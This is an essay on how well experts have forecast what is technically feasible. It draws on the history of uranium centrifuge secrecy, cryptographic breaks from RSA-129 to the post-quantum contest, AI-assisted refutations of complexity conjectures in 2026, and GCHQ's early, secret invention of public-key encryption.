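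Burr has found no record of exactly why the State Department objected. It may simply have disliked the idea of any country acquiring such equipment. Brazil got its machines a few years later, and American officials then said the machines were too few and outdated to worry about. But the State Department had recognized that a machine could be a poor investment for the United States and still be worth keeping from other countries.

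The centrifuge improved in the Soviet Union, where captured German and Austrian scientists, including the Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe, worked on it after the war. But a prisoner who returned to Germany told the CIA that one of his German colleagues didn't expect anyone ever to use centrifuges on an industrial scale. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) includes the CIA's 1955 report.

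Zippe was free to leave in 1956, and the next year the Commission brought him to Washington to describe his work. From 1958 it paid him to rebuild his machine at the University of Virginia. The project was unclassified and had cost $108,000 by April 1960. His design was much simpler than anything the Americans or West Germans were developing, and it ran reliably.

Early in 1960 the Commission received two studies that overturned its forecast. General Electric found that, after three years of development, the United States could build a centrifuge plant that produced enriched uranium at the Commission's current prices. Some 20 to 30 countries had most of the skills needed to build a small plant for weapons. Union Carbide, which ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, concluded that building a small secret plant would be "not too difficult". Its analysts thought that a highly industrialized country such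 as West Germany would need about five years to produce bomb material, a country such as Israel or Brazil about six and a half, and a country with little industry about eight, with foreign help.

The 1954 forecast had therefore proved wrong about cost within six years. It also left Washington in a weak position to keep the centrifuge secret, because the most advanced work outside the Soviet Union was no longer American. The Commission's staff believed that West Germany had the most extensive programme in the world, and its scientists published much of their research. The staff proposed spending about $2 million a year for three years to regain the lead.

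### Why Washington asked its allies for secrecy

By April 1960 the Commission had stopped releasing its own centrifuge research, but this achieved little while West German and Dutch scientists worked openly. The Commission's director of classification, Charles Marshall, worried that an unfriendly country such as China might buy good machines on the open market. Secret centrifuge plants would be small and hard to find, so officials couldn't count on detecting them later. The staff therefore recommended that the United States ask West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain to classify their latest work too.

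Some American diplomats thought this was a bad idea. Arthur Hartman, who handled European affairs at the State Department, foresaw "terrible problems". West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons, so secret nuclear research there would look suspicious. German companies might also suspect the Americans of protecting their own sales of reactor fuel, and ignore both governments. He preferred an international plant or a programme under Euratom, the European atomic energy organisation. The Commission's staff had a different alternative if the Germans and Dutch refused: doing the research without secrecy.

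In June 1960 John McCone, the Commission's chairman, told the secretary of state, Christian Herter, that export controls and secrecy could "hold the line" only "for a while". In the longer run he wanted to sell American reactor fuel so cheaply that other countries wouldn't bother to enter the business. At a closed session of a congressional committee on 30 August, Senator Clinton Anderson asked him how secret the centrifuge was if the Russians already had it. McCone thought this a fair question. He said that advanced countries such as Switzerland could develop centrifuges if they chose, and that controlling the secret might be "an almost entirely impossible thing", but he still believed "it is worth trying".

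McCone was making a sensible bet. Charles Sullivan of the State Department told the committee that the officials wanted to classify "any further developments". They weren't trying to hide what scientists had already published. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch centrifuge programme, had pointed out in July that the Germans had published a great deal of theory but not their practical know-how, and he thought this might be the key to restricting the technology. The British replied that someone might manage to enrich uranium for a bomb, inefficiently, with what was already in print, and the American team accepted this.

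The allies agreed more readily than Washington expected, although the West Germans insisted on keeping the talks secret. In August someone leaked them to *Nucleonics Week*, a trade publication. A German diplomat protested that if this was "a sample of what you call classification," his government might be better off without it. On 11 October *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* put the story on their front pages, one under the headline "Cheaper A-Bomb Process is Threat to Arms Control". Two days later West Germany confirmed that it was classifying the work. The Dutch followed early in 1961, completing an unwritten understanding among the four governments that was later called a gentlemen's agreement.

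The leaks may have undone some of the benefit of secrecy. Until 1960, the United States had tried the centrifuge twice and lost interest, which gave other countries a reason to ignore it without any effort by Washington. Newspapers then reported that American officials thought it cheap, promising and dangerous. They printed little that would help anyone build a centrifuge, but they publicly corrected the mistaken forecast of 1954.

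American officials also misjudged who already had the technology. Marshall was most worried about China, and in December 1959 he had written that it wouldn't have gaseous diffusion "for many years to come". According to Burr, nobody at the 30 August meeting knew that Moscow had already given China centrifuge technology.

### The Khan theft

The agreement held for about fifteen years. The Commission gave very few people access to centrifuge information. By the end of 1966, no more than about 600 Americans had held clearances for it, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and around half a million for nuclear weapons.

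The method's commercial success then made the secret harder to keep. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up a joint enrichment company, Urenco, and in 1972 the three governments asked for looser rules so that they could sell its technology. Two years later they moved some of the information into a category with easier clearance requirements. The United States did something similar in 1978 to cut the cost of building a centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. When many companies build the machines and many workers run them, information is bound to have more ways to leak than it does from a laboratory experiment.

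In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole blueprints from Urenco's Dutch plant. There is no sign that the looser rules of 1974 helped him. Pakistan used the designs to build a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta, but Khan and his associates also had to buy equipment through secret supplier networks in several countries. The United States tried to stop them, but the National Security Archive calls the effort half-hearted, because Washington had other Cold War priorities. Khan's network later supplied Iran and North Korea.

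### Could states have built centrifuges without the secrets?

The physicist and historian R. Scott Kemp argues that the secrets mattered much less than the Khan story suggests. Zippe's improvements were old engineering ideas that the wartime project had missed, and they needed no special materials, so there was no real secret to protect. Kemp concludes, in Wellerstein's summary, that nearly any state could probably build centrifuges. Kemp, Alexander Glaser and Houston Wood have also argued that technical controls alone can't stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

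Kemp's best evidence comes from Union Carbide. In 1960 the company's analysts wrote that nobody seemed to have connected even two centrifuges, though a working plant needs to connect them on a large scale. The Commission then paid the company to try. In Kemp's account, a team of no more than 15 people learned to make every part themselves and had a connected group of machines running within 15 months.

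This is impressive, but the team was copying a design it knew worked, inside a company with long experience of enrichment. Its success shows that a small group can reproduce a centrifuge, but not that one could have invented it without help. Kemp can answer that Zippe's progress reports from Virginia weren't classified, so any country could have started from them. With that answer, his argument holds for countries with good engineers. It is less convincing for countries with little industry, which Union Carbide's analysts didn't think could succeed alone.

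The best evidence that secrecy delayed other countries also comes from Union Carbide, whose analysts estimated in 1964 how long those countries would take with and without knowledge of American work.

| Type of country | Without knowledge of American work | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 8 years | 5 years |
| Some industry, such as Israel or Brazil | About 9 years | About 7 years, with some imported equipment |
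| Little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt | Couldn't do it alone | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

If these forecasts were right, keeping American work secret would delay a country with some industry by two or three years, and a poor one by much longer. But nobody has tested them, and in 1960 the same company had forecast that countries with some industry would need five years, without specifying any American help.

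The history since then doesn't clearly show how much secrecy helped. Only a few countries enriched uranium with centrifuges on an industrial scale before Khan's theft, as one would expect if the controls worked. But many countries didn't want a bomb, and those that wanted reactor fuel could buy it from the United States, as McCone had planned. Secrecy therefore accounts for at most fifteen years of delay, and probably less.

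Pakistan's decision to steal the designs suggests that they were valuable, since A. Q. Khan could have started from published work. They may have been worth less to Iran. The historian Feroz Hassan Khan thinks A. Q. Khan's network gave Iran a head start, but Kemp thinks Iran would have done better with a simpler type of machine than the ones it copied. If Kemp is right, copying a stolen design can even slow a country down by committing it to a machine that is hard to master.

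By 1967 a Commission task force held much the same view as McCone. It supported the agreement but couldn't rule out a country making "significant progress" using only unclassified information. McCone had expected the secrecy to work for a while, and that is roughly what happened.

### The bet on lasers

While European companies were selling uranium enriched in centrifuges, the United States dropped the technology again. In June 1985 the Department of Energy cancelled its unfinished centrifuge plant at Portsmouth in favor of a new method that used lasers to pick out atoms of uranium-235. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had developed the method, and the department expected it to be cheaper in the long run. The project passed to the United States Enrichment Corporation, which had taken over the government's enrichment business and became a private company in 1998. In June 1999 the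 company stopped work on the lasers because the likely returns didn't justify the risk and further spending.

The department's forecast was wrong about the competition. Centrifuges became the standard way to enrich uranium, and the company later went back to them. By 2012 its plan for more than 11,000 machines in Ohio had run into serious technical and financial trouble. The 1985 decision had some logic, because the Europeans already had a long lead in centrifuges and a new approach was a way to overtake them. But unlike the leaders of the wartime project, the department chose between the two methods before it knew which one worked.

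Quist notes that the department declassified or downgraded a significant amount of centrifuge information in 1985, the year it abandoned the method, but he doesn't say whether one caused the other. Once the department no longer planned to build the plant, it had less commercial reason to protect the technology. The risk of proliferation remained, since Pakistan was by then enriching uranium with stolen centrifuge designs. The releases covered selected details rather than whole designs, and there is no evidence that they helped anyone build a bomb.

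Laser enrichment stayed secret even after it had failed commercially. In 2001 the government ruled that a private company's laser process was classified (Aftergood 2012, *Declassification Proceeds Methodically at Energy Department*). Critics later opposed a licence for a plant using a process of this kind, called SILEX. They argued that building it would revive interest in laser enrichment around the world, and that secret laser plants would be even harder to detect than centrifuges (New Paradigms Forum, *From Rags to Enriches*). In the first argument, as with the newspaper stories of 1960, part of the danger comes from showing that the method is worth having.

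The government never managed to use the laser method it kept secret, but the calutron is a reason to be careful about calling that secrecy a false alarm. American experts were right that the calutron was a poor way for the United States to enrich uranium, and that was still true in 1991. But they wrongly assumed that Iraq would care about the same costs.

The official rules allowed this mistake. In 1967, after a long review, the Commission decided to keep classifying gaseous diffusion, centrifuges and any other method with "a reasonable potential for the practical production" of bomb material in substantial quantities. A classification officer applying that rule has to predict whether a method will be practical, which depends on who would use it. A method that loses billions of dollars is impractical for a company that has to make a profit at the market price of reactor fuel, but a government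 that wants one bomb can afford the loss.

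## How well have cryptographers predicted what can be broken?

Anyone who trusts a cipher, a procedure for scrambling messages, is predicting that no enemy will find a fast way to read the messages without the key, the secret number that unlocks them. Engineers can test a method of enriching uranium by building it, but building a cipher doesn't show whether it is secure. Its weakness becomes known only when someone finds a way to break it.

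Cryptographers can easily predict how long an attacker would need to try every key, and they can make such an attack hopeless by using longer keys. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's web traffic, has keys of at least 128 bits, so there are at least 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try that many. Predicting that nobody will find a shortcut is hard, because cryptographers can almost never prove it. Their evidence is usually that everyone who has looked for one has failed.

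Public-key ciphers are more exposed to shortcuts. Anyone can encrypt a message with the owner's published key, but only the owner's private key can decrypt it. The two keys have to be mathematically related, so an attacker who solves the problem linking them can calculate the private key.

### The 129-digit number

The best-known public-key cipher is RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977. Its security relies on the difficulty of factoring, because computers multiply two large prime numbers instantly but take very long to recover them from the product. In August 1977, Martin Gardner described RSA in his *Scientific American* column and printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129. The inventors offered $100 to anyone who could decrypt it. Gardner also reported Rivest's estimate that factoring a 125-digit number would take about 40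 quadrillion years.

In April 1994 Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced that they had factored RSA-129. It took them about eight months, with help from some 600 volunteers and 1,600 computers.

Most of the error was already there in 1977, though people often attribute it to how quickly computing improved. A table in the inventors' 1978 paper gives factoring times for a machine doing a million operations a second, including 74 years for a 100-digit number and 3.8 billion years for a 200-digit one. The formula behind the table gives roughly 10,000 years for a 125-digit number, trillions of times less than the figure in the column.

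The inventors' technical forecast was good, although their public one was badly wrong. For RSA-129, the formula gives about 20,000 years on one machine, or 12 years if 1,600 machines share the work. The volunteers had faster computers and a better method, so it is not very surprising that they finished in eight months. The paper also recommended 200-digit numbers for real use, and nobody publicly factored an RSA challenge number of that size until 2005.

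### The knapsack ciphers

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a rival public-key cipher based on the knapsack problem, which involves finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Computer scientists had already shown that this belongs to a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so it looked like a safer foundation than factoring.

Merkle was confident enough in his knapsack cryptosystem to offer $100 to anyone who broke the basic version. Shamir broke it in 1982. Merkle then offered $1,000 for breaking a stronger version, and Ernest Brickell won that prize in 1984.

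The knapsack cipher's designers were right that the general knapsack problem is hard. But the owner of the key has to be able to decrypt messages easily, so the cipher used easy knapsack problems disguised as hard ones, and attackers only had to undo the disguise. RSA had a weaker theoretical case, since nobody had shown that factoring is as hard as the general knapsack problem, but it has lasted far longer.

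### A competition with a full list of losers

These are famous cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often cryptographers are wrong. A competition organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is better evidence, because it has a complete list of entrants. A large quantum computer could break RSA and similar ciphers, so in 2016 NIST asked for "post-quantum" replacements. It accepted 69 submissions at the end of 2017 and published them for anyone to attack.

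The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein counted the casualties in a 2023 paper, *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*.

| Group of submissions | Number | Broken by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All those accepted | 69 | 33 (48 per cent) |
| Those unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 (25 per cent) |
| Those NIST selected for the second round | 28 | 10 (36 per cent) |

A design counts as broken here if a known attack takes any version of it below NIST's minimum level of security, even though longer keys can sometimes fix that. Still, every team thought its design was secure when it entered, and nearly half turned out to be wrong within six years. Of the designs that survived the first round, about 6 per cent failed each year.

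NIST's own choices failed more often than the survivors as a whole. This may not reflect poor judgement, since attackers concentrate on the designs most likely to win, and NIST also wanted fast, compact designs, which can leave less margin for error.

Two designs failed very late. Rainbow, a method for signing messages from 2005, was a finalist. In February 2022 Ward Beullens published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, whose attack recovers the secret key of the smallest version in an average of 53 hours. Reviewers had some warning, because his 2020 attack had already reduced Rainbow's safety margin.

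Cryptographers had almost no warning that SIKE would be broken. On 5 July 2022 NIST kept it in the competition for a fourth round of study. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. The idea behind SIKE had been public since 2011. The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, in a branch of pure mathematics that few cryptographers read.

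### RSA and AES in 2026

The public record for factoring an RSA-type number rose from 129 digits in 1994 to 250 in 2020. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears as Mathematicians Ask What* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic engineer used the company's Claude model to help factor a 270-digit number by coordinating computing capacity, without a new algorithm. The record therefore grew by an average of about 4.4 digits a year from 1994 to 2026. At that rate, it would take about eighty years to reach 617 digits, the length of the usual minimum key today (2,048 bits).

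A trend like this predicts how fast known methods improve, but a new method could suddenly end it. Google DeepMind researchers reported in November that supervised AI agents had found two weaknesses in RSA systems with 1,024-bit keys, an older and shorter size. On 29 November, America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), which tracks such claims, still listed no published factoring algorithm and no demonstrated break of a real-size key.

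The joint statement from OpenAI and Anthropic six days later made RSA's status harder to judge, because the companies haven't said which codes their withheld findings affect. The National Security Agency had responded to the findings by telling operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum codes immediately (Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026)). Post-quantum codes replace RSA and a newer family based on elliptic curves, so those seem the most likely to be affected, but this is an inference from the agency's instruction. Outsiders can say only that nobody has publicly broken RSA at recommended sizes.

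AES looks safer. NIST chose it in 2000 from 15 designs, after a public contest in which the competing teams tried to break one another's work. In 2011 three researchers found an attack on the full cipher that is about four times faster than trying every key, but it would still take trillions of years. AES isn't a public-key cipher and will stay in use after the move to post-quantum codes, so nothing in the agency's advice suggests that the new findings affect it.

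### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A cryptographer who trusts a cipher believes that no algorithm can solve a certain problem quickly. Computer scientists hold many beliefs of this kind, and in autumn 2026 AI systems settled several of them within weeks.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. 许 (2026) explains the puzzle with switches in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The puzzle is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches can be set in about a thousand ways, and a few hundred can be set in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe.

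Researchers had found methods that beat trying every setting, but the time these took still grew exponentially. ETH is the hypothesis that exponential growth is unavoidable, meaning there is some fixed number c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the worst puzzles with n switches. SETH is the stronger hypothesis that, as the rules get longer, no algorithm can do appreciably better than the 2^n steps of trying everything.

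Researchers had no way to prove outright that most problems are hard, so many of them proved that other problems must be hard if ETH or SETH is true. ETH implies, for example, that the obvious way to find a group of k mutual friends in a large network is essentially the best. SETH implies a similar limit for edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one piece of text into another.

In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident that assumptions such as SETH were true, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future. The forecast was fair, since the disproof came ten years and eight months later.

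On 16 October 2026, an Anthropic model found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that the model did this with no human input. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations on 26 October. OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof. Impagliazzo, who helped prepare it for release, called the first version completely unreadable.

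Other researchers quickly simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), which Fortnow posted on 28 October, lists shorter proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof and credited OpenAI's ChatGPT with extensive help (Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*). These researchers knew that ETH was false and had a proof to start from, so their speed doesn't show how soon they would have refuted it on their own.

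OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(n × f) steps, ignoring constant factors, where f is (log log n)/√(log n). Under ETH, f would have to stay above some fixed positive number, but this f shrinks towards zero as n grows. The decline is extremely slow. With a thousand switches, f is about 1, so the algorithm saves nothing. With 2^1000 switches, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, f is still about 0.3.

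The real algorithm is even less practical. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best version amounts to trying every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and rules, which no computer could store. ETH was false as mathematics, but it would not have misled anyone who used it to predict how long a real computer would take.

The problems that researchers had argued were hard by assuming ETH may still be hard, but the refutation removed that argument for thinking so. Fortnow also points out that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other famous problems, including subset sum, on which Merkle and Hellman built their cipher.

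### Which beliefs survived

Several other long-standing beliefs about algorithms met their test at about the same time.

| Belief | Result in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps | False: n^1.9992 is enough |
| Finding the shortest route between every pair of n places takes about n³ steps | False: n^2.9995 is enough |
| Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes only about n² steps | False: it takes about n^2.25 |
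| Unique Games Conjecture: even rough answers to certain puzzles are hard to find | True |
| VP ≠ VNP: a certain formula from algebra has no short method of calculation | True |
| Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture: quantum computers have no huge advantage on a broad class of yes-or-no questions | True |

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, reports in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* that the first two results came from Virginia Williams and Josh Alman, with the crucial idea from an Anthropic model. He and Andris Ambainis posed the last conjecture in 2009. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he joked that people should listen to him more in future.

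The beliefs that failed specified the exact speed of the best possible method, and two of them were wrong only in the third or fourth decimal place of the exponent. The belief about multiplying tables was wrong in the other direction, as the problem is harder than many experts thought. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of n² without, in his view, any strong argument for it. The beliefs that survived claimed only a broad barrier between easy and hard problems. Ciphers depend on both kinds of prediction. RSA fails completely if factoring is easy, but a modest improvement in factoring matters only to people who chose short keys.

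These results don't show how often the experts are right overall, though. Aaronson understood that OpenAI had tried its model on about 4,000 problems for its October release and solved roughly a tenth of them. The solved problems may not be typical, and the experts could be right or wrong about some of the others.

Experts also found it hard to predict when a proof would come. In 2006 Gasarch expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by 2011. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. He acknowledges in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch 2026) that in January 2026 he predicted a proof by 2046. That was also literally correct, but he had been thinking of ten to twenty years, and the proof came in October 2026.

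### How near is a proof about P and NP?

The largest of these questions is whether P equals NP. P is the set of problems that computers can solve in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. NP is the set of problems, such as 3-SAT, whose answers computers can check that quickly. Almost everyone believes that NP contains problems that are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

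Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that P ≠ NP, but disagree about how soon anyone will prove it. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026), Fortnow predicts that he won't see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every possible fast algorithm fails, including every possible neural network, and he sees no good approach. He compares using language models on the problem to cavemen working together to reach the moon.

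Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt "in my bones" for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Two results from that week had persuaded him. One was the proof of VP ≠ VNP, which *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes as having been a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The other was the proof that multiplying matrices takes more than n² steps. He had never expected that to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

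If Aaronson was right about the difficulty of multiplication, P ≠ NP should be within reach, but he may have overestimated how hard multiplication was. In October he had noticed that P ≠ NP was missing from OpenAI's long list of solved problems, "surely not for lack of trying".

Fortnow's record is a reason to discount his forecast. In 2022 he wrote that the field was a long way from an AI system that could fill in the details of his own proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he concedes that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. He has given up predicting what AI will prove next, but makes an exception for P and NP. Patrick, a reader, replied to his December post that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months, so Fortnow's confidence implies that people wouldn't solve the problem in centuries either. This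 is a good objection to a forecast covering a whole lifetime, but a weaker one to Fortnow's narrower claim that a proof needs techniques AI won't invent on its own. His record makes that claim doubtful too.

A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't tell cryptographers which ciphers are safe. If P = NP, fast methods would exist in principle for breaking all public-key ciphers, but Aaronson (2026) explains in *Every call* that secure cryptography requires more than P ≠ NP. The knapsack ciphers, for example, were broken even though the general knapsack problem is as hard as any in NP.

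### When expert consensus has been a good guide

Long survival under public attack is the best evidence that a cipher is sound. A crude rule, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is that after n years without a failure, the chance of one in the next year is 1/(n + 2). The rule gives about 8 per cent for the idea behind SIKE, which was eleven years old in 2022, and 2 per cent for RSA, which is in its forty-ninth year.

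A scheme's age is a poor measure of its security if few people have tried to break it. Rainbow was 17 years old when Beullens broke it, but it had attracted much less attention than RSA until it became a serious candidate for a standard. Attackers also need to be independent. The experts who reviewed SIKE had similar training, and adding reviewers helps little if none of them knows the relevant theorem.

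Old and heavily attacked designs have often shown signs of weakness before they failed. In 2005, researchers led by Xiaoyun Wang found a serious theoretical weakness in SHA-1, a widely used function for making digital fingerprints of files. The first public demonstration that two different files could share a SHA-1 fingerprint came in 2017, so users had twelve years to replace it. SIKE had no users when it was broken, but any users would have had no time to replace it.

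AI weakens the evidence from past failed attacks. Laplace's rule assumes that attackers next year will be about as capable as they were in the past. ETH survived 27 years of human attention before AI models refuted it, and Aaronson thinks it would be "*astonishing* good luck" if every cipher now in use survived the new AI mathematicians. Forty-nine years of failed attempts on RSA still show that people find it very hard to break, but they are much weaker evidence that it would be hard for an AI system that can quickly try unfamiliar combinations of ideas.

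Hiding a cipher's design prevents public scrutiny. The Mifare Classic chip, which transport systems and offices have used in around a billion cards, went on sale in 1994 with a secret cipher. Researchers worked out the design from the chips in 2007 and 2008 and broke the cipher within months. The manufacturer, NXP, asked a Dutch court to stop one team from publishing, and the court refused. Secrecy had protected the chip for about 13 years, but it also kept NXP's customers from learning how weak the cipher was before they bought the cards.

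Even the open record covers only the attackers who publish. Intelligence agencies also employ cryptographers, who may break a cipher and tell nobody.

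## Did agencies that made secret discoveries in cryptography see their worth?

Intelligence agencies invent ciphers as well as break them, and they have only their own staff to judge what an invention is worth. The most famous of these inventions is public-key encryption. Three employees of GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, worked it out several years before academics did, but GCHQ made little use of it.

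### How GCHQ got there first

In the 1960s a sender and a receiver had to hold the same secret key before they could exchange a message, so armed forces had to distribute and guard vast amounts of key. James Ellis of GCHQ recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, including him, thought this was unavoidable.

Ellis changed his mind after he read a wartime Bell Telephone report. In it, an unknown engineer suggested that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver knew what he had added and could subtract it. The system was impractical, but it needed no shared secret because the receiver did some of the scrambling himself. One night Ellis wondered whether ordinary encryption could work the same way, and he proved in a few minutes that it could.

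In a proof he wrote up in January 1970, Ellis imagined three enormous tables that anyone could see. The receiver picks a secret random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the entry to the sender. The sender looks up this entry and the message in the second table to get a scrambled message. The receiver looks up the scrambled message and the secret number in the third table to recover the original. An eavesdropper can see the tables and everything the two people send, but can't work out the secret number if the tables are large and random enough. Nobody could build tables that big, so Ellis had shown only that the idea was possible.

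Ellis was weak in number theory and left the practical side to colleagues. On 20 November 1973 Clifford Cocks described a method in which the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and sends the product, which the sender uses to scramble the message. Only someone who knows the two primes can easily unscramble it. This is essentially RSA, and Ellis calls the differences superficial.

Two months later Malcolm Williamson wrote up a different scheme. He then thought of a simpler one, in which two people each choose a secret number, exchange the results of a calculation and both arrive at the same large number to use as a key. He didn't write up the simpler scheme until 10 August 1976. He explained that he had come to doubt the whole theory, because he couldn't prove the method was secure.

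### What outsiders did with the idea

In June 1976 two researchers in California, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, presented the general idea of public-key encryption at a conference, but they had no practical way to do it yet. In a classified paper that July, Ellis agreed that it could be done but thought Diffie and Hellman had little idea how. *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history Bomgardner wrote for the US National Security Agency (NSA), reports that they found a way the next month. It was the same as Williamson's simpler scheme, apart from one small restriction.

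Ellis had good reason to expect a longer wait, since his own colleagues had taken almost four years to get from his proof to a practical cipher. Outsiders took ten months, from the conference in June 1976 to the first RSA paper in April 1977. One comparison can't show that open research is always faster, but the outsiders had the advantage that anyone who read about the problem could try to solve it, including three people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom Diffie and Hellman had not recruited.

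The NSA noticed quickly, and on 15 October 1976 one of its officials, Andrew Arenth, concluded in a memo that non-secret encryption, GCHQ's name for public-key cryptography, was "a 'SECRET' no longer". In 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler worried that public-key ciphers would give foreign targets better protection. He was even more concerned that the rest of the world was learning cryptography, which would erode the agency's lead.

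GCHQ said nothing publicly for another two decades. Burksblog's *NSA Critiques Public Key Cryptography* (2013) points to a secret 1986 NSA review that cites Ellis, Cocks and Williamson, so the NSA was still treating the British work as secret ten years after its main ideas became public. Ellis wrote his history in 1987, and GCHQ released it in December 1997, shortly after he died. His original papers stayed classified until 2016, when GCHQ's director published two of them alongside a speech (The Register's *GCHQ* (2016)).

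Diffie had heard a rumour about Ellis and went to see him in 1982. The NSA warned Ellis beforehand that Diffie "was causing trouble". Ellis's classified memo says they each drank three pints of strong cider, which left Diffie befuddled, and that Diffie suddenly asked how Ellis had invented non-secret encryption. Ellis replied, "Who said I did?" According to the journalist Steven Levy, Ellis admitted that Diffie's side "did a lot more with it than we did". The memo doesn't mention this, but Ellis was reporting to his employer on a secret he had promised to keep, so he had good reason to omit it.

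### Why GCHQ made so little of it

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier thinks that GCHQ discovered the mathematics of public-key cryptography without understanding why it mattered. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998), he argues that armies pass keys down the chain of command and that soldiers rarely need to send secrets to strangers, as businesses and private citizens routinely do.

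Schneier goes too far when he adds that the British didn't see their invention as a way to manage keys, because Ellis started from that problem. But Schneier is probably right about digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The title of the RSA paper puts signatures first. Ellis praises RSA because the same operation encrypts and decrypts, which simplifies the equipment. He doesn't mention that this also makes signatures easy, since the owner can apply the private key first and anyone can check the result with the public one.

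Slow computers were another obstacle. RSA's inventors estimated in 1978 that a fast computer would need a few seconds to encrypt about 100 letters, which was far too slow for most military traffic. According to Schneier, the first American military device to use public keys, the STU-III, didn't appear until the 1980s. Slow hardware explains why GCHQ built nothing in 1974, but not why it missed signatures, which need no more computing power than encryption. Outsiders had the same slow machines but published anyway, and others found uses as hardware improved.

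Secrecy made the problem worse by keeping the idea from people who had other uses for it, even inside friendly governments. A leading American designer of systems for monitoring nuclear test bans first read about public-key encryption in *Scientific American*, and started work on it immediately. Monitoring boxes have to send data that the host country can read but can't forge, which digital signatures allow. By 1986 RSA was running in American boxes around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan (Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*). GCHQ had kept most of the solution secret since 1973.

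Williamson's doubts suggest that secrecy also makes it harder to judge whether a method is secure. He couldn't prove that his was, and only a few cleared colleagues could try to break it. Diffie and Hellman had no proof either, but years of failed public attacks gave people a reason to trust their method.

GCHQ kept public-key encryption secret but neglected it, so its handling of the method counts as a miss. The secrecy may still have helped the agency read other people's messages by delaying the use of public keys by foreign governments and companies. But Ellis describes secrecy as the normal practice of his profession, and nothing in his history suggests that anyone weighed the benefits of keeping this idea secret.

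### A secret that the agencies valued

The NSA and IBM handled differential cryptanalysis very differently. To attack a cipher with this technique, an analyst encrypts pairs of messages with a known difference and compares the results. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a system to protect its cash machines. IBM's cipher became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977.

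In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team that designed DES, writes that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. They called it the "T attack" and chose the cipher's internal tables largely to resist it. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. IBM and the NSA had decided that publishing the reasons would reveal the attack, which worked against many ciphers, and so reduce the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography.

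Outsiders found the attack in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break a simple version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, one of RSA's inventors, began their work the same year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir soon published a general version.

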